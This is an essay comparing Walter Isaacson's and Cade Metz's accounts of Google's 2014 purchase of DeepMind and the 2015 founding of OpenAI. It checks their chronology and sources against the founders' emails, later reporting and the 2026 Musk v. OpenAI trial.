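# Walter Isaacson and Cade Metz on the sale of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

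## How did Isaacson and Metz each get the story?

DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything the human brain can do. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. OpenAI began in California in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab, partly because its founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, told the story in *Genius Makers*, published in 2021. Walter Isaacson, the biographer of Steve Jobs and Benjamin Franklin, told it in *Elon Musk*, published in September 2023. The books cover many of the same events but don't always agree about who did what, or when.

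Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, invested in DeepMind before the sale and later co-founded and helped fund OpenAI. Larry Page co-founded Google and was running it when it bought DeepMind. He and Musk were close friends until they fell out. Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer, led DeepMind. Sam Altman headed the start-up investor Y Combinator in 2015 and became OpenAI's chief executive. Greg Brockman, who also co-founded OpenAI, came from the payments company Stripe and became OpenAI's president.

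The remaining two are scientists. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples and work very loosely like the neurons in a brain, including long stretches when most of his field saw no value in them. Ilya Sutskever was his student, and Google paid $44 million for the two of them and another colleague. Sutskever then worked at Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group, until he left for OpenAI.

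### Isaacson at Musk's side

Antonio Gracias, an investor and old friend of Musk's, kept telling Isaacson that he should write about Musk, and eventually put the two of them on the phone. They talked for an hour and a half. Isaacson told The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. (2023) that he asked to spend one week a month with Musk for two years, in every meeting, with nothing off-limits. Musk would have no control over the book and would not read it in advance. Musk agreed, and announced the biography on Twitter before Isaacson had told his own publisher.

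Isaacson says Musk kept the bargain and excluded him only from highly classified discussions. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that Musk also encouraged colleagues, relatives, ex-wives and girlfriends to speak candidly, and that he opened up himself in interviews and in texts sent at 3 a.m. Morris (2023) gave the book's length as 688 pages in *Walter Isaacson's Elon Musk biography will hit the streets in September*. The critic Ron Charles, in a review quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, put the number of interviews at more than a hundred.

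That is extraordinary access, but it began only in 2021, two years before the book's publication in September 2023. By then Google had owned DeepMind for about seven years and OpenAI was more than five years old. Isaacson could watch Musk buy Twitter, but for the sale of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI he depended on what people remembered and chose to tell him.

Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, the adaptation of his book that TIME ran six days before the book's publication, quotes Musk throughout and Hassabis on how the two of them met. The only direct quotation from Altman is something he told Kara Swisher, the one journalist Isaacson names as a source in the adaptation. The adaptation doesn't mention Metz, Brockman or Sutskever, though the book does cover Sutskever's move.

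Page appears often in the adaptation, but Isaacson never cites a conversation with him. Isaacson writes that Page was "dismissive" of Musk's fears about AI and thought one of Musk's arguments was sentimental nonsense. According to Fortune's (2023) summary of the book, Musk explained the disagreement to Isaacson. If most of the account comes from Musk, readers are getting Page's side of the quarrel from his opponent.

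The same thing happens with the DeepMind safety board, the outside oversight body that Google promised when it bought the company. Isaacson calls it a "safety council". Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman all attended its one meeting, but Isaacson reports only the opinion of Musk, who thought the board was worthless.

None of this makes the account false. Musk was there, and Isaacson's two years in his company are about the best evidence one could have of what Musk feared and why he thought Google a bad owner for DeepMind. Isaacson also witnessed some of what followed, which an outside reporter would not have. In March 2023 Musk summoned him to Austin, had him leave his phone in the house in case someone used it to listen in, and told him on the patio that he was starting his own AI company.

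But the scene in Austin also shows when Musk gave Isaacson some of his account. Isaacson writes that a month earlier Musk had called Altman in and challenged him to justify turning a nonprofit into a business, and that Musk resented having founded and funded OpenAI only to be left out. So Musk told Isaacson at least some of what he said about AI while he was setting up a competitor to OpenAI and attacking it in public. People in that position tend to remember their own part in a founding as large and the promises made to them as clear, though their memories may be accurate.

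A mistake elsewhere in the book illustrates the risk. One Friday night in September 2022, Musk called Isaacson, who was at a high-school football game. Musk told him that Ukraine was using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for a surprise attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea, and that he was not going to allow it. Isaacson wrote that Musk had turned Starlink off along the Crimean coast. Musk later said that the service had already been unavailable there, and that the decision that night was whether to switch it on.

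Isaacson corrected the passage. He told the Economic Club that the correction didn't change his main point, because Musk had the power to make the attack fail either way. That's fair, but Isaacson got the order of events wrong even though he spoke to Musk by phone on the night of the attack, and his corrected version also came from Musk. For 2012 to 2015, he was working from memories about a decade old.

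Casey Newton, a journalist who had followed Twitter closely, also noticed a tilt, writing in Platformer's *Nine wild details from the new Elon Musk biography* that Isaacson's view of the company "skews much closer to Musk's than mine does". Newton didn't accuse Isaacson of flattery, and added that readers looking for evidence of Musk's blunders at Twitter would find it. Isaacson is quite willing to make Musk look bad, but he less often departs from Musk's point of view, at least on AI.

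The book's form adds to this. Isaacson tells the life in order, in short chapters with plain titles such as "Starlink, 2015 to 2018", and he agreed with GeekWire that he chose this structure because so much was going on in Musk's life. Short scenes are easy to follow but leave little room to note that two people remember a conversation differently. The adaptation covers the struggle over who would buy DeepMind in five sentences, which mention no rival to Google except Musk.

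### Metz among the researchers

Metz came to the story through AI researchers. He was a senior staff writer at Wired before he joined The New York Times, where his beat includes AI. He got the idea for the book in Seoul in 2016, when he watched a DeepMind program beat a champion at the board game Go. In *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI*, a write-up of a talk Metz gave for the Computer History Museum, Hackford (2021) reports that the people behind the technology fascinated Metz, especially Hinton, who became the book's central character.

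According to Penguin Random House's page for *Genius Makers*, Metz's reporting drew on "hundreds of interviews". If that is accurate, he did more interviews than Isaacson, and on a narrower subject. Isaacson's hundred-odd interviews had to cover not only AI but also Musk's childhood in South Africa, rockets, cars, several marriages and Twitter.

The opening of each account gives a fair idea of the result. Metz's *Genius Makers* begins in December 2012 with "The Man Who Didn't Sit Down", according to the table of contents at Barnes & Noble. The man is Hinton, who has a bad back and is auctioning his work to the highest bidder, with several billion-dollar companies wanting to hire him. Isaacson's adaptation also begins in 2012, at almost the same date, but with Musk, a billionaire who has just begun to worry about AI, meeting Hassabis at a conference.

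Metz then goes back to 1958 and works forward through twenty-one chapters. One of the book's four parts is titled "Who Owns Intelligence?" and includes the chapters "Rivalry", "Hype" and "Anti-Hype". A timeline, a list of the people involved and thirty pages of notes follow the main text.

Metz's first chapter shows how he handles evidence. It is about Frank Rosenblatt, the Cornell professor who built an early neural network called the Perceptron. Metz reconstructs a 1958 demonstration from press reports of the time, quotes what Rosenblatt told a reporter over coffee, and contrasts the excited headlines with Rosenblatt's 1962 book, in which he blamed the press for much of the controversy around his work. The reader can usually tell from the sentence whether a line comes from a newspaper, a magazine or Rosenblatt's own writing.

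That kind of checking is easier for 1958 than for 2014, because there was no comparable public record of what Google's executives said to DeepMind's founders, or of what OpenAI's founders said to one another. Metz relied on interviews for the recent chapters, so his scenes inside companies and at private dinners are only as reliable as the memories of the people who were there. The same is true of Isaacson's account, but Metz interviewed more of the people on the other side of these dealings.

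This method shows competition well. A researcher knows what each company offered, who telephoned, and what his colleagues were paid. When enough researchers' accounts are combined, Musk's attempt to keep DeepMind from Google starts to look like one approach among several, which is not how it looks in Isaacson's telling.

Metz's reliance on researchers also has weaknesses. Researchers are poor witnesses to Musk and Page's late-night conversations at Page's house, and many of them worked for, or held shares in, the companies they were describing. Metz was aware of this problem. In the museum talk, he described companies that exist to promote themselves and that push back against, or push out, people who challenge their version of events, but an interviewer may still have to rely on people with ties to those companies.

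The two books aren't quite independent, so a point on which they agree doesn't necessarily have two separate sources. Isaacson endorsed *Genius Makers* in print two years before his own book came out, writing that "Metz explains this transformative technology and makes the quest thrilling". He may have only skimmed it, but he probably knew Metz's version when he wrote his own. When the books agree, Isaacson may have followed Metz, or both may have heard the same story from the same person.

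The contrast between a Musk book and a researchers' book also has limits. The publisher's description of *Genius Makers* introduces OpenAI as "a new lab founded by Silicon Valley kingpin Elon Musk" and doesn't mention Altman, Brockman or Sutskever. Publishers write such descriptions to sell books, so this one shouldn't count as Metz's considered view. But it suggests that people widely credited the lab to its most famous founder in 2021, well before Isaacson wrote about it.

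### What came out afterwards

Metz returned to the story in December 2023, three months after Isaacson's book appeared, when he and three colleagues at The New York Times published a long article on the rivalry over AI, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reprinted. They had spoken to more than eighty executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, including two guests at the birthday party where Musk and Page argued. The article dates the party to 2015, while Isaacson dates it to 2013. The article is separate from *Genius Makers*, so a detail that appears only in the article is not evidence of what Metz knew or wrote in 2021.

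Where the founders' emails exist, they are better evidence than anyone's recollection. They became public from 2024, some through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and some because OpenAI posted them in its defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gathers both sets, starting with a message from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015.

The messages are valuable because their writers didn't yet know how the story would turn out. At 9:29 on the morning of 8 December 2015, for instance, Musk was telling Altman how to word the announcement of the lab: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." We don't have to rely on anyone's memory for that. But the collection starts more than a year after Google bought DeepMind, so it contains no messages from the time of the sale. It also leaves out whatever people settled over dinner. And the two sides in a lawsuit played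 a large part in choosing which messages the public would see. OpenAI, for example, presented its selection in a timeline to argue that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company in 2017 and walked away when he didn't get control of it.

There is also sworn testimony. Musk sued in 2024, claiming Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Over three weeks the jury heard Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among others, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk testified for three days and told jurors the case was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman testified that Musk had never opposed the for-profit plan and had at first demanded a 90 per cent stake, according to Taha's *Jury throws out Musk case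 against OpenAI* (2026).

The witnesses testified under oath, and opposing lawyers could question them. But they were describing events up to a decade old, in a case where Musk wanted about $150 billion in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts. That very likely affected what they remembered.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for bringing his claims. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The Decoder (2026) reproduced the verdict form, on which jurors answered questions about the time limit but did not decide the allegations themselves.

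So the court made no finding on what the founders promised one another in 2015, or on whether anyone broke a promise. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that the jury didn't decide the main question, and OpenAI's victory doesn't prove its version of the founding.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge thought he would have a hard time, because whether he sued too late is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. As of 26 May, his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the trial, on antitrust claims, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*.

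The trial was about OpenAI. The main new source on DeepMind is *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book by Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis extensively and also spoke to his collaborators and critics, according to the Council's *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. His book calls for the same care as Isaacson's, because Mallaby spent many hours with Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google, just as Isaacson did with Musk, who tried to stop the sale.

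## Why did DeepMind sell to Google, and what part did Musk play?

In Isaacson's telling, Musk helped to set off the sale of DeepMind and then failed to stop it. In 2012 he met Hassabis, who told him AI might be dangerous. Musk put $5 million into the company and told Page about it, and at the end of 2013 he learned that Page planned to buy it. Metz explains the sale by the market for AI researchers, whose pay rose so fast in late 2012 that a small company in London couldn't keep up. The two explanations are compatible, but if Metz is right, DeepMind would have needed a rich owner even if Musk had never mentioned it to Page.

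### Lunch at the rocket factory

Hassabis and Musk met at a conference organised by Peter Thiel's investment fund, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article on the rivalry over AI (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Thiel was DeepMind's first major investor. In 2010 he and his fund agreed to invest £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million. The fund had also backed Musk's company SpaceX, so Musk and Hassabis already had an investor in common.

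Hassabis then visited SpaceX, where he and Musk talked in the canteen. Musk said he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness could survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might become superintelligent and decide to get rid of people. Isaacson writes that Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and promptly invested $5 million to monitor DeepMind. Metz and colleagues tell nearly the same story, but in their version Hassabis replied that the Mars plan would work so long as the machines didn't follow people there.

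The conversation between Hassabis and Musk is the best-supported scene in Isaacson's account of the sale. Hassabis told Isaacson that he and Musk "hit it off right away" and that he visited the factory, and the Times reporters described much the same conversation. Musk's reason for investing is harder to check. He later warned the world about AGI, so he would naturally prefer to remember his investment in a company trying to build it as a way of keeping watch. But Metz and colleagues report that he broke his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run, which suggests he wanted something besides a return.

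The lunch that Isaacson presents as Musk's awakening can also be read as a successful pitch for money. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for his first meeting with Thiel, and opened with chess because he knew Thiel loved the game. "I thought that would be my unique hook in," he told the Times. Musk was planning a refuge on Mars, and Hassabis likewise appealed to his interests by describing AI as a danger that could follow him there. Hassabis may have meant every word. He and his co-founders had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher whose circle included people worried about the dangers of AI, and Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

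### Who told Page?

Isaacson writes that Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after that lunch. Isaacson doesn't name his source for this, and Page hasn't given his own version. Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, roughly agrees. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of it, Musk bragged to Page about his investment, and this was "possibly important" in prompting Google to buy the company.

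In another story, Page was on a private plane with Musk and Luke Nosek, a PayPal co-founder who had also invested in DeepMind. Musk and Nosek were looking at an update from Hassabis about a program that had taught itself to play the Atari game Breakout. The program had learned to send the ball round the edge of the wall of bricks so that it bounced along the top. Page wanted to know what they were watching. If that's how it happened, the updates that let Musk monitor DeepMind also helped interest Google in the company. Metz and colleagues say only that Page saw a demonstration of the Atari program and wanted to be involved.

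These accounts can't all describe the first time Page heard of DeepMind, but most of them say Musk was the link, and Mallaby had no need to flatter Musk. So Musk probably did tell Page about it. The dates are compatible too, since Musk could easily have heard of Google's plans a year after its interest began. Three people told the Times reporters that Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire DeepMind by the end of 2012, and Isaacson says Musk heard of Google's plans at the end of 2013.

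Musk also brought Page and Hassabis together in person. In Mallaby's account, they talked at Musk's birthday party in June 2013, at a castle in Tarrytown, New York. By the Times's timeline, Google was already interested in DeepMind, so the party can't have prompted that interest, but it gave Hassabis time with the one executive who could promise him what he wanted. Hassabis has since said he felt Page understood what DeepMind was for.

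Isaacson writes that Musk and Page quarreled about machines replacing people at Musk's 2013 birthday party in the Napa Valley, and that Musk was "therefore dismayed" by Google's plan to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues date the quarrel to July 2015. If they are right, it came about eighteen months after the sale and can't explain why Musk opposed it. Musk may have distrusted Page by 2013 anyway, since Isaacson describes many late-night arguments between them, but the sequence of insult and then counter-bid looks wrong.

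### The price of three researchers

In the autumn of 2012 Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, published a nine-page paper on a neural network that recognised common objects such as flowers, dogs and cars far more accurately than anyone had expected. Within days Baidu, the Chinese internet company, contacted them, and it soon offered $12 million to hire all three for a few years. Hinton asked whether he could invite other offers. He then formed a company, DNNresearch, with three employees and no products, because he thought the big firms would pay more for a company than for three academics.

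Metz (2021) describes the auction in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, an extract from *Genius Makers*. Hinton ran it that December from room 731 of Harrah's casino hotel at Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid by email, and after each bid the others had an hour to raise it by at least $1 million. DeepMind offered its own shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because he had decided he wanted to work at Google.

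Hinton is clearly the main source for what happened in the room, and Baidu's Kai Yu for some of the rest. DeepMind's part in the bidding stayed hidden for years. Hinton concealed the bidders from one another, and when asked in 2017 who they had been, he mentioned the contracts he had signed with Microsoft, Baidu and Google but left out DeepMind.

Metz later changed one part of the story without drawing attention to it. In the book, Microsoft drops out, returns, and leaves for good at about $22 million. In the 2023 article, for which the reporters had documents detailing the auction, Microsoft quits as the price passes $30 million, comes back at $37 million and then leaves again. The documents are better evidence than the accounts Metz had from people who were there. The book's figure for when Microsoft, one of the four bidders, gave up was therefore at least $15 million too low. The error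 is small, but it is a reason for caution about the details of any scene from these years that has no documents behind it, including Isaacson's.

DeepMind leaves the auction early in both versions, and that is the part that matters for the sale. Google had paid $44 million for three people. Musk's entire investment in DeepMind was about a ninth of that, and less than half of what Baidu had offered before the auction began. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best protection against someone turning its technology into something dangerous. Once the tech giants were buying researchers at these prices, Metz and colleagues write, he decided he had no choice but to sell.

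Mallaby adds a second pressure, the difficulty of raising money. Thiel had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else was betting on AI, but by late 2012 he would put in no more money because the company had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. The LessWrong *Book review* calls the second reason bizarre for 2012, which seems fair. Hassabis disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. He wasn't keen to join Google either, but the review takes his decision to give up a good deal of control as a sign of how much he wanted to do science.

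### What Google promised and Facebook wouldn't

*Genius Makers* begins its account of Google's side of the purchase with Page's 2013 strategy meeting on a South Pacific island, where he told his executives to "really go big" on deep learning, the technique behind Hinton's network. Alan Eustace, then Google's head of engineering, took this as permission to hire the best people in the field. That December he flew to London to inspect DeepMind, and he wanted Hinton there to judge the science.

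Hinton's back kept him off commercial flights, because airlines made him sit for take-off and landing. Eustace, who was used to designing unusual equipment for his own record-breaking parachute jumps, chartered a private jet and rigged up a harness so that Hinton could fly lying down. The trip connects Google's two purchases, because Google was using Hinton, whom it had won in the auction, to assess DeepMind, which had bid against it for him.

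Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. *Genius Makers* reports that the founders would have made about twice as much from Facebook as from Google. In an interview with Fortune, Hassabis confirmed that Facebook (now Meta) had made the higher offer and discussed why he sold to Google anyway.

The founders required that the buyer not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. In their 2023 article, Metz and colleagues write that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, would not agree to these conditions and that DeepMind then sold to Google. Metz had already reported the same two conditions in his book.

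Mallaby explains the refusal differently. After talking to Zuckerberg, Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could credibly promise enough computing power, and according to the *Book review*, Hassabis chose it mainly for that reason. In the Times account, the founders turn down a fortune for the sake of safety, while Mallaby portrays Hassabis as a scientist looking for an owner who will put his project first and pay for the machines.

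Safety and computing power probably both motivated the sale, but computing power explains more of it. If safety had been decisive, Musk should have been an attractive buyer, since he said he was more frightened of AI than anyone. But he couldn't offer Google's data centres. Google also had Google Brain to put neural networks into its products, so it could leave DeepMind in London to do research. The demand for oversight may have come less from Hassabis than from his co-founder Suleyman, who in Mallaby's account was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

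The founders still gave up money by insisting on the conditions. But the promise of oversight required little of Google in 2014, because the technology it covered didn't exist, and the board is known to have met only once.

Accounts of what Google paid also differ. Metz and colleagues give $650 million, as does The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book. Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023) gives $500 million without a source, probably repeating early press reports. The higher figure is much better supported. Hassabis made $136 million, according to The Spectator. If Facebook's offer would have doubled that, he turned down roughly another $136 million, though this estimate combines figures from two different books and is only rough.

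### The call from the closet

The sale was well advanced by the time Musk tried to intervene. Isaacson writes that Musk and Nosek tried to raise the money to stop it. During a party in Los Angeles, they went into an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis. Musk argued that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Hassabis sold anyway, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

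Three people were on that call, and Isaacson reports only Musk's words. The scene is plausible, but the closet, the hour and the line about Larry all seem to come from Musk or from Nosek, who was on Musk's side. Isaacson quotes Hassabis on the first meeting with Musk but not on this call.

Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind is better supported, because Mallaby, who had long conversations with Hassabis, also reports it and dates it to early 2014. Hassabis had no reason to make Musk look like a serious buyer. Mallaby is more skeptical of the motive. He says that Musk wanted the company "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", and that a year later he was still bitter and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. Musk also began calling Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a video game called *Evil Genius*. This unflattering portrait of Musk comes partly from Hassabis, just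 as Isaacson's comes partly from Musk himself.

Musk did not come close to buying DeepMind. Business Insider reports that his bid never reached the company's board. Only Google and Zuckerberg made comparable offers, although The Spectator describes a bidding war that also included Musk. He had a few weeks at most, and Google had already sent Eustace and Hinton to London.

By another account, Musk offered to pay in Tesla shares. Tesla was then worth about $20 billion, so he could have matched Google's $650 million with a little over 3 per cent of the company. But DeepMind would have kept needing money and computers for years, and it was doubtful that Musk could raise enough without Thiel. According to this account, he also wanted DeepMind to work on self-driving cars, which its founders didn't want as their main job. Isaacson gives only Musk's fear of Page as a motive for the bid, but if this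 account is right, Musk had a commercial motive as well.

### How much did Musk matter?

Musk's $5 million was more than twice Thiel's first investment, and it must have been welcome when Thiel was about to stop funding DeepMind. But it gave Musk no say in the sale. Google bought the whole company, and Musk made a profit but had no influence over what DeepMind did next.

If Musk mattered, it was mostly because he told Page about DeepMind. But Facebook also found DeepMind, with no reported help from Musk. The obvious guess is that Facebook heard about it from Thiel, who sat on its board and had backed DeepMind from the start, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. Hinton knew of DeepMind and its ambition because it had bid for him in the auction, and he was on his way to Google within weeks. Page was also telling his executives to make a big push into deep learning, so it's hard to believe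 Google would have missed DeepMind for long. Musk probably got Page interested sooner, and his party gave Page and Hassabis a chance to build a rapport, which may have helped Google when Facebook offered more money.

Musk's bid had no effect on the sale that anyone has identified. Google didn't have to outbid him, and the founders' two conditions were meant for any buyer. The failed bid most affected Musk himself, who had lost both the company and his way of keeping an eye on it.

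## What led to the founding of OpenAI in 2015?

According to Isaacson, the loss of DeepMind was one of a series of setbacks that drove Musk to start his own lab. Musk quarreled with Page at Musk's birthday party in 2013, Google then bought DeepMind, and the DeepMind safety board met only once, in a meeting Musk thought worthless. Isaacson writes that Musk therefore began hosting dinners to discuss how to counter Google and make AI safer. In May 2015 he took his worries to President Obama and concluded that Obama understood but wouldn't act. Musk then turned to Altman, and at a small dinner in Palo Alto the two decided to found OpenAI.

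Two of the six steps are probably out of order, though each seems to follow from the one before. The earliest emails about the lab also show Altman approaching Musk.

### The quarrel in Napa

Isaacson and the Times reporters agree that the quarrel took place at a birthday party for Musk in the Napa Valley, and that Page called Musk a speciesist, someone biased in favour of their own species. In Isaacson's version, Musk argued that without safeguards machines might make people irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, even in consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought a machine's consciousness would be just as valuable, and accused Musk of speciesism. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human.

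Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page sat by a firepit after dinner, on the first night of a three-day party, while some of the thirty-odd guests gathered round to listen. Page is a little less chilling in their account. He expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Musk said that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. Many of the guests seemed amused, and went to bed thinking they had heard another esoteric Silicon Valley debate.

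Isaacson very probably has the wrong year for the conversation. The Times reporters, who spoke to two of the guests, date it to July 2015. Musk also placed it in 2015 when he testified in April 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

The party took place in 2015, but Musk and Page may already have argued about this in 2013, on one of their late nights at Page's house. Musk later called the insult "the last straw", which implies there had been others, and Page may even have used the word before.

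### Altman's email

By July 2015 Musk had agreed to help start a rival to Google. On the evening of 25 May, in the first message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told him he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Some sort of nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the researchers would get start-up-style pay if the project succeeded. Two hours later Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation.

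On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. Five trustees, including Musk, Altman and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Altman hoped Musk would come by about once a month, but said Musk's public support alone would help with recruiting. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

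So Altman seems to have approached Musk, although Isaacson writes that Musk "turned to" Altman. The two may have discussed a lab before Altman wrote, but in his first message Altman appears to be trying out an idea on a potential backer, and the idea already included a nonprofit and the rivalry with Google.

The emails fit better with Isaacson's account of the Obama meeting, for which Musk is his only source. Musk says he explained the risk and suggested regulation. In June, Altman emailed him about a public letter on regulation. Altman wanted to hold the letter back until the lab was under way, and was happy to release it without Musk's signature. Musk was clearly involved in discussions of regulation at about the time he says he raised it with the president.

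### Two meetings in August

The safety board met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX, according to Metz and colleagues. Besides the people Isaacson names, the attendees included Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival. Suleyman gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could cause an explosion of disinformation, that people who lost their jobs would blame Google, and that the company would need to share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it took away.

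This supports Musk's low opinion of the board better than anything in Isaacson's account. One of DeepMind's founders had given a warning, and the executives who now controlled the company had dismissed it. But the meeting came nineteen months after the sale and about three months after Musk saw Obama, so it can't have caused what Isaacson says it did.

Musk, Altman and several researchers discussed a new lab over dinner in a private room at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park, at about the same time as the safety board meeting. Brockman, who was there, dates the dinner to August 2015 on his blog. This is consistent with Metz and colleagues, who place it a few weeks after the July party. Neither account gives the day, so the dinner could have come just before or just after the meeting.

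| Date | Event | Place in Isaacson's order |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google announces its purchase of DeepMind | Second |
| May 2015 | Musk talks to Obama | Fifth, after Musk's own dinners |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman proposes a lab to Musk | Not mentioned |
| 24 June 2015 | Musk agrees to Altman's plan | Not mentioned |
| July 2015 | Page calls Musk a speciesist in Napa | First, dated 2013 |
| August 2015 | Rosewood dinner | Sixth, placed in Palo Alto |
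| 14 August 2015 | DeepMind safety board meets | Third |

The sale of DeepMind is the best-supported step in Isaacson's account of the founding. It came first, Musk had tried to prevent it, and Google was still the company that he and Altman wanted to counter in 2015. Isaacson's placement of the talk with Obama is also plausible. Musk may well have held his own dinners, but the board didn't prompt them, since it hadn't yet met when they began.

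The idea for OpenAI predated the quarrel, though the quarrel may have made Musk more determined. In June he had agreed to a plan that required little more from him than his name and an occasional visit. By November he was offering to cover whatever part of a billion dollars other donors didn't provide.

### Who built the lab?

The Penguin Random House blurb for *Genius Makers* credits the lab to Musk, but Metz's 2016 article in Wired gave Musk a less central role. According to the article, Altman arranged the Rosewood dinner, which brought Musk together with Brockman, Sutskever and other AI researchers. They wanted a lab outside the control of Google or anyone else, but none of them was sure that the best people would leave their employers to join it. Brockman soon decided to build it anyway and worked on it full-time. Metz and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI to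 co-found its competitor Anthropic, was also at the dinner.

Brockman has described the evening before and after the founders fell out. He wrote on his blog that everyone came with their own ideas but that Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. In court in 2026, he recalled that Musk arrived an hour late and that he himself got a ride home with Altman. He also said Altman was around much more often than Musk in the early days, according to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

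By then Musk was trying to have Brockman removed from his position, so Brockman had a strong reason to play down Musk's part. He had a reason to play it up when he wrote the blog post, because Musk was helping to pay for the lab. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Musk could have turned up late, impressed everyone and left the work to other people.

Isaacson's small dinner in Palo Alto is probably the Rosewood dinner, which was in Menlo Park, the next town. If so, he leaves out everyone except Musk and Altman and makes the decision sound more settled than it was. On 20 November Altman was still planning a nonprofit called YC AI. This fits Brockman's later testimony, reported in The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, that the lab was originally going to be a research arm of Y Combinator. Musk objected that it should be independent, and he thought an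 ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. Two days later Brockman was asking Musk for name ideas.

Musk made his biggest contribution that same day, when he told the founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of the $100 million they had been considering. He said $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to make up any shortfall. He eventually gave at least $38 million, according to Roytburg. Altman seems to have had the idea for OpenAI and Brockman did much of the building, but the lab would have been smaller and less credible without Musk.

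### Why make it open?

Isaacson is more reliable on the founders' reasoning than on when events happened. He reports that they discussed at dinner whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or with many independent ones. They preferred many, because competing systems would act as checks and balances on one another. Musk wanted "something like a Linux version of AI", referring to the free operating system whose code anyone can use and change, so he thought OpenAI should publish its source code.

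He also thought AI would be safer as an extension of individual people's wills than as a system that could develop its own goals. This later became one of his reasons for founding Neuralink, which makes brain implants.

Both ideas appear in the emails. In June 2015 Altman wrote that "the distributed version of the future" seemed the safest, and in December Musk's draft of the launch announcement described AI as an extension of individual human wills. But Altman also wanted a continuing discussion about which work to publish. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity. This would give the decision to a planned board of five, although the lab was meant to keep power out of the hands of a few.

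Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, shared Musk's fears but saw a problem with OpenAI's plan to share its research. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). Bostrom told Metz for the Wired article that if you have a button that could do bad things to the world, "you don't want to give it to everyone". If OpenAI published everything, bad actors might get hold of a powerful system before anyone had made it safe. If it held things back, Bostrom wondered how it would differ from Google or Facebook. He acknowledged that a nonprofit lab could make it less likely that one group would monopolise superintelligence. He also thought that sharing research freely would speed up AI, at least in the short term.

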